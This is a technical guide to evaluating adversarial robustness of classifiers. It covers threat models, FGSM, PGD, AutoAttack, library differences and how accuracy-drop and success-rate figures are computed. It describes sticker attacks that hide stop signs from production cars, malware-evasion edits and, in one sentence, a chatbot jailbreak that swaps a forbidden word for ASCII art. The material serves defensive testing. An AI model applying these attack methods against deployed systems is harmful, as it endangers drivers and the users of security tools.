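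Kamal and colleagues based their budgets on what people could see. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and chose the largest acceptable changes by majority vote, setting the limits at 16/255 for L∞ and 2 for L2. Carlini and colleagues note that an L∞ change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

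### Where distances fit badly

A sticker changes a small part of a picture by a large amount. A black sticker on a white surface has an L∞ distance close to 1, and so does a poster that covers the whole surface, so L∞ distance does not distinguish between them. A better budget specifies the sticker's area, position and printable colours, and requires that people still recognise the object. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones, because the pattern has to survive different angles, lighting and the camera.

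Printing can also change which attack works best. In the digital ballot tests, two of the neural networks had a robust accuracy of 0% under the L∞ attack. After Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned the altered images and removed some of the noise, both networks read all of them correctly. Other attacks lost less of their effect when printed, and one cut the accuracy of one of these networks to 71%. This complicates the view of Carlini and colleagues that a model that fails under small digital changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. An attacker who allowed for the printer while designing the pattern might still have done better.

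Evaluators can limit how many words or characters an attacker changes in a text, but this doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Adding "not" changes one word and may reverse the correct answer. Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that replaced a forbidden word with a drawing of it made from keyboard characters, which kept the meaning even though the text was completely different. Evaluators who set a word limit therefore also need to check that the correct answer has not changed.

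Fields in tabular data often depend on each other. If an attacker changes the packet count or the total bytes in a network traffic record, the average packet size must change too. Attack methods designed for images ignore such rules and can produce records that no real connection could generate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical for this reason and because outsiders cannot access the gradients. It also notes that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are easy to generate. The threat model for such data should list the fields an attacker can alter, their permitted ranges and the rules that connect them.

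Altered malware has to run and do the same harm as the original file, but it doesn't have to resemble it, so an attacker may add a large amount of unused data. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) accepts a change to the numbers a detector reads only if someone can build a working program that has the changed numbers. For malware, the budget is a list of permitted edits, and the evaluator should run each altered file to check that it still works.

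### Threat model for a traffic-sign reader

Many cars have a camera that reads traffic signs. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole model and changes the pixels of a stored image. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observed that it was unclear how this setting applied to vision systems in use. For a car on the road, it is better to start from what an outsider can reach. Anyone can put a sticker on a sign, and many people can rent the same type of car. Few can alter the pixels between the camera and the model, and those who can may have easier ways to interfere with the car.

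The right-hand column below gives a possible threat model. The limits on area, drive-pasts and computing are example values that an evaluator would have to justify.

| Assumption | Usual research setting | Sign reader in a production car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | The car fails to show a stop sign |
| Knowledge | The whole model | Public models and documents about the car |
| Permitted change | Every colour value by up to 8/255 | Stickers on up to 20% of the sign, which drivers can still read |
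| Queries | No limit | 1,000 drive-pasts in a rented car, with only the display visible |
| Computing time | Often no stated limit | One week on one graphics processor |
| Sensor path | None; the model receives the altered file | Sticker, daylight, windscreen camera, the car's own processing |
| Success | One wrong answer | No stop sign on the display before the car passes it |

The query limit follows from the time each attempt takes. If one drive-past takes five minutes, an attacker can make 96 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 attempts would take about two working weeks. At the same pace, 100,000 queries would take about four years. If the attacker could run the camera unit on a workbench, the limit would be far too low, so the evaluator should check whether this is possible.

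Computing time is harder to limit, because attackers can work on their own machines for as long as they like. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can take 100 steps along the gradient but not 1,000. More computing does not always help much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), trying more candidate changes at each step strengthened the attack, but with diminishing returns. The one-week limit is mainly a measure of how hard the evaluator tried.

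The sensor path determines which attacks the result covers. For example, a test with stickers in daylight provides no evidence about the attack using infrared laser reflections cited in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars with a narrower threat model. Their attacker designed stickers using public models, without using the cars to improve the stickers. They tried each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and substitute model three times. Two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car every time, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

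One likely reason is that three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it was out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once. When Wang and colleagues included this memory in their calculations, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

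The test conditions limit how far these results apply. The cars approached the sign at 5 mph, in sunshine, from about 50 metres away. At this speed the approach takes about 22 seconds, compared with less than five at 25 mph. The slow approach gave the cars more time to recognise the sign, so the tests may understate how well a hiding attack works in normal traffic.

### Two errors a reviewer can find

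One error is choosing a perturbation budget because the model passes the test at that budget. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a defended image classifier has a robust accuracy of 76.13% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 74.66% at 4/255, 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. If a buyer requires robust accuracy of at least 70%, a supplier could run all four tests, report only the result at 4/255 and pass.

The single figure doesn't show this, so the reviewer should ask why the supplier chose 4/255. A good answer refers to the attacker or to what people can see, and the supplier should have written it down before the first test. The reviewer should also ask for a graph of accuracy against budget, which Carlini and colleagues recommend extending until the attack always succeeds. If the reported budget is the largest at which the system still meets the required accuracy, and the supplier has no independent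 reason for it, the supplier probably chose it to pass. The supplier should also explain a budget smaller than the one other evaluators use for the same data, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Another error is to assume that the attacker does not know about a defence that the supplier has publicly described. The *DRIFT* figures above come from tests with an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The paper presents them as an upper bound and reports stricter tests separately, but a supplier could quote only the higher figures. Carlini and colleagues reject the assumption even for black-box attackers, citing the long-standing security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

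A supplier may keep a small secret, such as a new random number that the system draws for each input. Carlini and colleagues require that the supplier can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot work it out from queries. A fixed random value added to every output fails this test, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

To check whether an evaluation understates what an attacker could know, the reviewer can search the product manual, patents, published papers and public code for the defence, and compare what they reveal with the attacker's stated knowledge. The reviewer should also check which system the evaluator used to compute the altered inputs, even if the test is labelled "white-box", because the evaluator may have given the attacker the classifier but not the defence in front of it. If the evaluator used the classifier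 without its defence, they assumed an attacker who did not know about the defence.

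## Choosing and running the attacks

Once the threat model is settled, the evaluator has to search the permitted changes for ones that make the model fail. The choice of attack and its settings can change the reported figure considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 51.31% accurate under a 50-step attack but 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, at the same budget of 8/255. A supplier who ran only the 50-step attack would overstate the classifier's robust accuracy by at least 8.88 percentage points.

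### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes the input once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM uses only the signs of ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It moves each input value up or down by the whole budget ε, whichever raises the loss. The evaluator then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4 and answers "yes" if s is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4), s = 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the answer is "yes". This is correct, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. With the usual loss for such a classifier, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient is about (−1.28, 0.85). The first component is negative and the second is positive, so the attacker raises the loss by lowering x₁ to 0.4 and increasing x₂ to 0.5. The new score is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.2,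 and the classifier wrongly answers "no".

The step lowered the score by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. No other change within the budget could lower it further, because both values have moved as far as the budget allows in the harmful direction. By the same arithmetic, the smallest budget that works is 0.3 / (3 + 2) = 0.06. FGSM is therefore exact for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at a budget of 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

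A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the signs at the starting point may be wrong further along. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as a fast method rather than an optimal one. FGSM results are least reliable for models trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way and cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same attack they had used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, another classifier trained on FGSM examples had a clean accuracy of 84.89%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.00% at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues explain that such training can make the gradient near an image point in a useless direction, and they advise evaluators never to use FGSM as the only attack.

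### Projected Gradient Descent

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and Π is the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. For an L∞ budget, the projection moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attacker computes a new gradient before each step, so the search can change direction.

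With a step size of 0.04, PGD moves the input from the example above to (0.46, 0.44) and then to (0.42, 0.48), where the score is −0.1 and the answer is already wrong. A third step would move it to (0.38, 0.52). Each value would then be 0.12 from its original, so the projection returns the input to (0.40, 0.50), the point that FGSM reached in one step.

Poor settings can make the attack fail even on this simple classifier. With a step size of 0.01 and five steps, each value moves by only 0.05 and the score stays at 0.05. The evaluator would record a correct answer even though a damaging change exists within the budget. On images, five steps of 1/255 likewise cover only part of a budget of 8/255. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth between the limits and miss damaging points in between.

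Carlini and colleagues report that full-knowledge attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one defence required a million. Using many steps does not by itself make an attack strong. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so the remaining computing time is wasted.

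PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the budget. Evaluators therefore repeat the attack from several random starting points and count the input as a failure if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Carlini and colleagues still recommend trying random starts at least once, to check whether they change the result, and mention that 10 or more starts have worked well.

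Restarts need more care when the model is random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that can reject an input and whose answers vary between runs. It will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if an evaluator submits it often enough. Counting every such rejection as a successful attack would make the reported accuracy too low, so the paper estimates the probability of a correct answer instead.

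### The choice of loss

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If p is almost 1, this gradient is almost zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The model gives that class a probability of about 98%. Multiplying all logits by 100 never changes which class has the highest score, so the model makes the same decisions and is no more robust. But the probability is now so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the model appears to resist an attack that relies on the gradient.

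Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved almost nothing until they divided the logits by a constant. They proposed another loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The value becomes positive when the model gives a wrong label. The formula needs at least three classes, so an evaluator of a malware detector with two outputs has to use another loss, such as the difference between the two logits.

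The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Croce and Hein tested attacks on 43 models and found that the best version of PGD with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, and also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

### AutoAttack and the re-tested defences

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that the result does not depend on how well an evaluator tunes them:

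- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, run for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also with nine target labels. The attack succeeds if this change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

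Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks progress at set points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not cut at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each cut, it continues from the best point found so far. Starting with large steps lets the attack explore the permitted range before smaller steps refine the result.

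An image on which every attack fails requires a lot of computation. An Auto-PGD step takes two passes through the network and a FAB step takes three, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). With Square Attack's queries included, the total is about 9,700 passes per image, compared with 40 for a 20-step PGD attack from a single starting point.

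Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models that always give the same answer to the same input. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The drop was typically about four percentage points, but it exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. A few published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain some of the small differences but not the large ones. For the exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84% against a published 52.81%, which the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

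The table shows how the attacks differ on five of the CIFAR-10 models. Two are the models by Mądry and colleagues and by Atzmon and colleagues, and the other three are 2020 defences by Zhang and Xu, by Pang and colleagues, and by Xiao and colleagues. The figures are accuracies in percent at budgets of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
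|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

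In the published figures, Zhang and Xu's model was more than 20 points better than the older model by Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it was almost eight points worse. The results for Pang and colleagues' model limit the conjecture that PGD is the strongest gradient-based attack. Auto-PGD uses gradients with either of its two losses, yet it left 89.48% of the images correctly labelled with one loss and none with the other. For the model by Mądry and colleagues, the two losses gave nearly the same result.

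Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable single attack. It was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model. For models with random behaviour, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because it leaves inputs so close to the decision boundary that a small variation in the model can undo the attack. All nine results for these models were also below the published figures. An evaluator who runs the standard version on such a model should say so, since it does not include this averaging.

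Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had argued that attacks' default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them on existing defences, and that evaluators should design an attack for each defence. Croce and Hein reply that even papers that tried to follow this advice produced poor evaluations. A fixed set of attacks makes ordinary weaknesses harder to overlook but cannot cover every new defence, so a developer who proposes a defence needs to test it with both a fixed set and an attack designed for it.

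### Newer and cheaper tests

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

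Several recent papers run AutoAttack with less computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and attacks only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. The paper's reason for the shorter runs is that vulnerable images usually fail early and extra steps do little to the others. The weaker test can still make the reported accuracy too high, and the smaller sample adds error in either direction. For an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 2,500 images and 1.0 with 10,000. The paper's models can be compared with each other because they were all tested the same way, but a one-point lead over a RobustBench entry would be weak evidence of greater robustness.

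*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead returns to FGSM and PGD. It compares a broad range of image classifiers, most of which have no defence, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to an accuracy below 10%. Weaker attacks leave visible differences between the models. The ranking may be useful for research, but a buyer should not read the scores as robust accuracy, because a stronger attack would defeat almost every model on the list. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection matters if the system includes a detector, but the classifier still gets the altered images wrong.

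Robustness can also be estimated without running an attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a measure called RDI does this from how well a model separates the classes internally, and is about 30 times faster than PGD. This could help developers sort through many candidate models. However, such a score provides no altered inputs for others to check, so it cannot replace accuracy under attack in a report.

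### The same attack in different software

Most evaluators download an attack from a software library, and two libraries may implement it differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and the original developers' code. Each implementation ran with default settings on nine image classifiers and could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

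Their measure, optimality, compares attacks over a whole range of budgets. For each attack, they draw a curve of the model's accuracy against the budget and calculate the area under it. A strong attack brings the accuracy down at small budgets and leaves a small area. They also draw a best curve, using the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. The optimality of an attack on one model is

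optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero, A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the best curve. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, A is 0.045 and A* is 0.03, then ρ × ε₀ is 0.09 and the optimality is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 75%. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀ scores zero. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality over the models.

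For L∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, the two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, and FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any category, which is a reason to run several. The scores are relative to the best attack in the collection, so even a score of 100% would not prove that an attack finds the smallest possible change.

Scores sometimes differed more between libraries than between attacks. For L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the original code and about 26% with the library ART. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which was one in the original code and five in ART. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original code scored 39.1% for L∞ changes, compared with 97% for the library AdvLib. The two used different losses by default. Using the developers' own code therefore does not guarantee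 a strong test.

Extra random starts normally strengthen an attack, but in the ART result they used up the limited number of passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. An evaluator who tests at one fixed budget and has enough computing time might get a good result from the same code. The comparison does show that "we ran Auto-PGD" is an incomplete description. The report should also give the library and its version, the loss, and the number of steps and starts. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to examine an implementation before using it, especially for safety-critical or regulatory purposes.

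### Checks on the results

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a faulty attack even when the true robust accuracy is unknown. A reviewer can do most of them using the figures in the report.

Running an attack for more steps should not raise the accuracy under attack. A 100-step attack can do at least as well as a 20-step one because it can keep the best point from the first 20 steps. If the accuracy rises, a likely cause is software that returns the last point instead of the best one, a flaw that Cinà and colleagues found in many implementations. The evaluator should also double the number of steps. If the accuracy then falls noticeably, the attack had not finished and needs a longer run.

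Passing this check is limited evidence that a defence does not mask the gradients, because an attack also gives stable results when the gradient is zero and it never moves from its starting point. PGD with cross-entropy on the model by Atzmon and colleagues could pass a doubling test for this reason, even though a different loss halves the accuracy. The 2023 paper on stochastic smoothing found only a marginal drop in accuracy between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD and stable results across restarts, and took this as a sign that the defence did not mask the gradients.

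A very large budget must reduce accuracy to chance or to zero. Once the attacker can turn every image plain grey, the model can only guess, which gives 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes. Without any limit, the attacker can replace each image with one from another class, and accuracy must be zero. If the model still gives correct answers then, the evaluator must be applying the attack wrongly, because no model could resist it. Accuracy must also never rise as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, one model's accuracy under AutoAttack falls as expected, from 44.82% at 8/255 to 30.05% at 12/255, 19.60% at 16/255 and 7.89% at 32/255.

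This check catches attacks that do not work at all, but it can miss inefficient ones. The ART version of Auto-PGD for L1 changes succeeded on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images with an unlimited budget, despite its low optimality.

An attack that only queries the model should not beat one with full knowledge of it, because an attacker with full knowledge could run the query attack too. If the query attack does better, the usual explanation is that the gradients are misleading, and the evaluator should improve the attack that uses them. In the table above, the query-only Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues to 20.44%, while the best attack with gradients reduced it only to 32.34%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the expected pattern, with Square Attack leaving the highest accuracy of the four attacks.

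A defence can still be useful when a query attack does slightly better than the gradient attacks. On handwritten digits, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a model by Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. The gradient attacks therefore missed some failures, but the model was still robust on most digits. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining the inputs on which only the query attack succeeds. They also suggest running a plain random search on about a hundred inputs, with a few hundred thousand samples each, to see whether it finds anything the other attacks missed. A weak result from the query attack is less reassuring for models with random behaviour, because the randomness can defeat that attack too.

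## Calculating the accuracy drop and related figures

After running the attacks, the evaluator knows which test images the model labels correctly without an attack and which it still labels correctly under each attack. The same results can give an accuracy drop of 37 or 43 percentage points and an attack success rate from 39% to 49%, depending on the formula.

In an invented example, model A classifies 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and gets 940 right. It gets 560 right under attack 1 and 580 right under attack 2, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255. It gets only 510 right under both attacks.

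### Worst case and average over attacks

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the model gets right whichever attack the evaluator uses:

accuracy under attack = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over attacks a of 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here a(xᵢ) is the altered image that attack a makes from image xᵢ, and the list of attacks includes leaving the image unchanged. For model A, the result is 510/1,000 = 51.0%.

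The average accuracy under the two attacks is 57.0%. This overestimates robust accuracy, because the model classifies 120 images correctly under only one of the attacks, and an attacker who knows the model can try both. Adding a third attack that causes no errors would raise the average to 69.3%, although the model would be no more robust.

Reporting accuracy under only the strongest single attack, here 56.0%, is better but still overstates robustness. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example of this overestimate. If there are as many attacks as images and each attack breaks a different image, the model's error rate under any single attack is close to zero, yet an attacker can break every image. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting per image, but note that the strongest attack often comes very close to the worst case in practice. In the AutoAttack results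 for the model by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the strongest attack and worst-case accuracy differed by only 0.24 percentage points.

The per-image count applies to an attacker who can test several altered images before using one. Goodfellow points out that such testing may be unrealistic if the attacker has little time or does not know the original image in advance. He suggests that an attacker who cannot query the target choose the altered image that fools the most substitute models. The evaluator would then count only the result for that image.

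Some published scores still use averages. *Beyond Accuracy* takes the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD and divides it by clean accuracy. This formula gives model A √(56.0 × 58.0) / 94.0 = 60.6%, whereas dividing worst-case accuracy by clean accuracy gives 54.3%. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) suggests averaging over different manipulations, weighted by how important or likely each is. This weighting suits fog or sensor noise better than attacks, because an attacker will choose whichever manipulation works.

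### The drop and the relative drop

The two measures of lost accuracy are:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack

relative drop = accuracy drop / clean accuracy

Model A has an accuracy drop of 94.0 − 51.0 = 43.0 percentage points and a relative drop of 43.0/94.0 = 45.7%. Since "a drop of 43%" could mean either measure, a report should write "points" for the accuracy drop. The Software Engineering Institute defines robustness as performance under attack divided by performance without attack, which is one minus the relative drop.

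Another invented classifier, model B, has a clean accuracy of 80.0% and an accuracy under attack of 49.0% on the same images. Its drop is 31.0 points, or 38.8% in relative terms. B has the smaller drop by both measures, but A classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack.

To weigh these results, the Software Engineering Institute uses the probability q that an input has been manipulated:

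expected accuracy = q × accuracy under attack + (1 − q) × clean accuracy

If a fraction q of inputs are attacks, A's expected accuracy is 94.0 − 43.0q percent and B's is 80.0 − 31.0q percent. A leads by 14 points if there are no attacks and by 2 points if every input is an attack. If all errors are equally harmful, A is the better choice at every value of q, even though its accuracy drops more under attack.

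The same calculation shows when a real gain in robustness justifies a loss of clean accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model with and without a training defence called AWP. The undefended model had a clean accuracy of 89.4% and an accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack, while the defended one had 79.9% and 50.3%. The defence lowers accuracy by 9.5 points on clean images and raises it by 50.3 points on attacked ones, so it raises expected accuracy if q is above 9.5 / (9.5 + 50.3), or about 16%. If wrong answers under attack do more harm than ordinary errors, the defence is worthwhile at a lower q.

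### Attack success rates

The attack success rate has at least four versions, which give different results for model A:

| What the evaluator counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images that at least one attack breaks (430) | Images correct without an attack (940) | 45.7% |
| Correct images that at least one attack breaks (430) | All images (1,000) | 43.0% |
| All images with a wrong label under attack (490) | All images (1,000) | 49.0% |
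| Successful attempts by either attack (380 + 360) | Attempts on correct images (2 × 940) | 39.4% |

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates the success rate by dividing by the number of images the model gets right without an attack, which makes the rate equal to the relative drop. The formula given by Cinà and colleagues divides the number of wrong labels by the total number of images, so it also counts the 60 images that model A already got wrong as successes. Only this second formula gives a rate equal to 100% minus accuracy under attack, and only for untargeted attacks, because a targeted attack can produce a wrong label that isn't the one the attacker wanted.

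"Adversarial accuracy" is just as ambiguous. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, it is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, 51.0% for model A. In Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software library, it is the share of initially correct classifications that remain correct, 510/940 = 54.3%. Guo and colleagues define it as the share of altered images that the model gets wrong for white-box attacks, and the share it gets right for black-box attacks. Their white-box tables must also report the share it gets right, despite the definition, because the undefended model scores 0.0% under the strongest attacks.

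Mixing denominators can also distort the drop. *Evaluation Metrics*, from the HEART library of testing tools, uses "robust" for accuracy over all images and "adversarial" for accuracy over the initially correct ones. It suggests subtracting either from clean accuracy. For model A, subtracting the "adversarial" figure gives 94.0 − 54.3 = 39.7 points, which is neither the drop nor the relative drop. If every attack had failed, the result would be 94.0 − 100 = −6.0 points, which would wrongly imply that the attacks had improved the model.

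A reviewer can avoid these problems by asking for three counts: all test images, those classified correctly without an attack, and those still classified correctly under every attack. These are enough to calculate the accuracy drop, the relative drop and every success rate in the table except the per-attempt rate.

### Accuracy at every budget

All the figures so far are for one budget. To cover a range of budgets, the evaluator can run attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, calculate the curve of accuracy against budget as

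ρ(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ dᵢ > ε ]

dᵢ is the size of the smallest successful change that any attack found for image i, or zero if the model already gets the image wrong. The curve starts at clean accuracy, and the drop at a budget ε is ρ(0) − ρ(ε). Like a single accuracy under attack, the curve is an upper estimate.

The median smallest successful change is the middle value of dᵢ, or roughly the budget at which half the images fail. At 8/255, model A misclassifies 490 of the 1,000 images, so its median is above 8/255. Model B misclassifies 510, so its median is 8/255 or less. But if the evaluator leaves out the 200 images that B misclassifies without an attack, only 310 of the remaining 800 fail at 8/255, so B's median is also above 8/255. Evaluators should therefore state which images the median covers. Images that no attack breaks should count as having a very large dᵢ, and the median is still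 defined as long as they make up less than half of the total.

Leaving out the images on which an attack failed can produce misleading scores. In the Holistic AI documentation, "empirical robustness" is the average size of the change to an image relative to the size of the original, calculated only over successful attacks. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model, but the score is set to zero when no prediction changes, so a model that resists every attack would get the lowest possible score.

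Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting curves instead of accuracy at a single budget, because the ranking of models can change with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found clear examples of this among four CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. A model trained on adversarial examples was the best of the four at 1/255, with 62% accuracy, and the worst at 8/255, with 8%. Another model had 57% accuracy at 1/255 but was the best at 8/255, with 27%. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

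The area under the curve summarises it in one number, the average of dᵢ. Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it does not fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs. Scionis and colleagues divide the area by that of an imaginary best model, which matches the most robust of the tested models on each image. The resulting ranking does not depend on one chosen budget, but a model's score can fall when a stronger model is added to the comparison. A buyer who has a particular attacker in mind still needs the value of the curve at that attacker's budget.

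### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score, so there is no single right or wrong answer per image. The HEART library replaces accuracy with mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box sufficiently, often by at least half of their combined area. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is its mean over all C classes:

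mAP = (1/C) × Σ AP_c

mAP drop = clean mAP − mAP under attack

The relative drop is again the drop divided by the clean value. If a hypothetical detector's mAP falls from 60% to 35%, the drop is 25 percentage points and the relative drop is 41.7%.

Mean average precision (mAP) can hide a complete failure on one class. Suppose a detector has an average precision of 60% on each of ten classes, and an attack makes it miss every stop sign without affecting the other classes. The mAP falls only 6 points, from 60% to 54%. The HEART documentation recommends additional measures for objects that the detector misses, invents or mislabels. For the stop signs, a suitable measure is the share of previously detected signs that the detector misses under attack.

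Taking the worst case over several attacks is also harder, because average precision ranks the boxes from all images together and is not an average of scores for each image. The evaluator can choose the most damaging attack for each image by a stated rule, such as the number of missed objects, and then calculate mAP once over the resulting images. A different choice of attacks might give a lower mAP, so the result is still an upper estimate.

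The accuracy-drop rule in ISO's draft requires metrics that suit the task. It refers to other documents for classification, regression, clustering, recommendation and language tasks, but to none for object detection. Evaluators who use mean average precision (mAP) should therefore justify that choice and state how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct.

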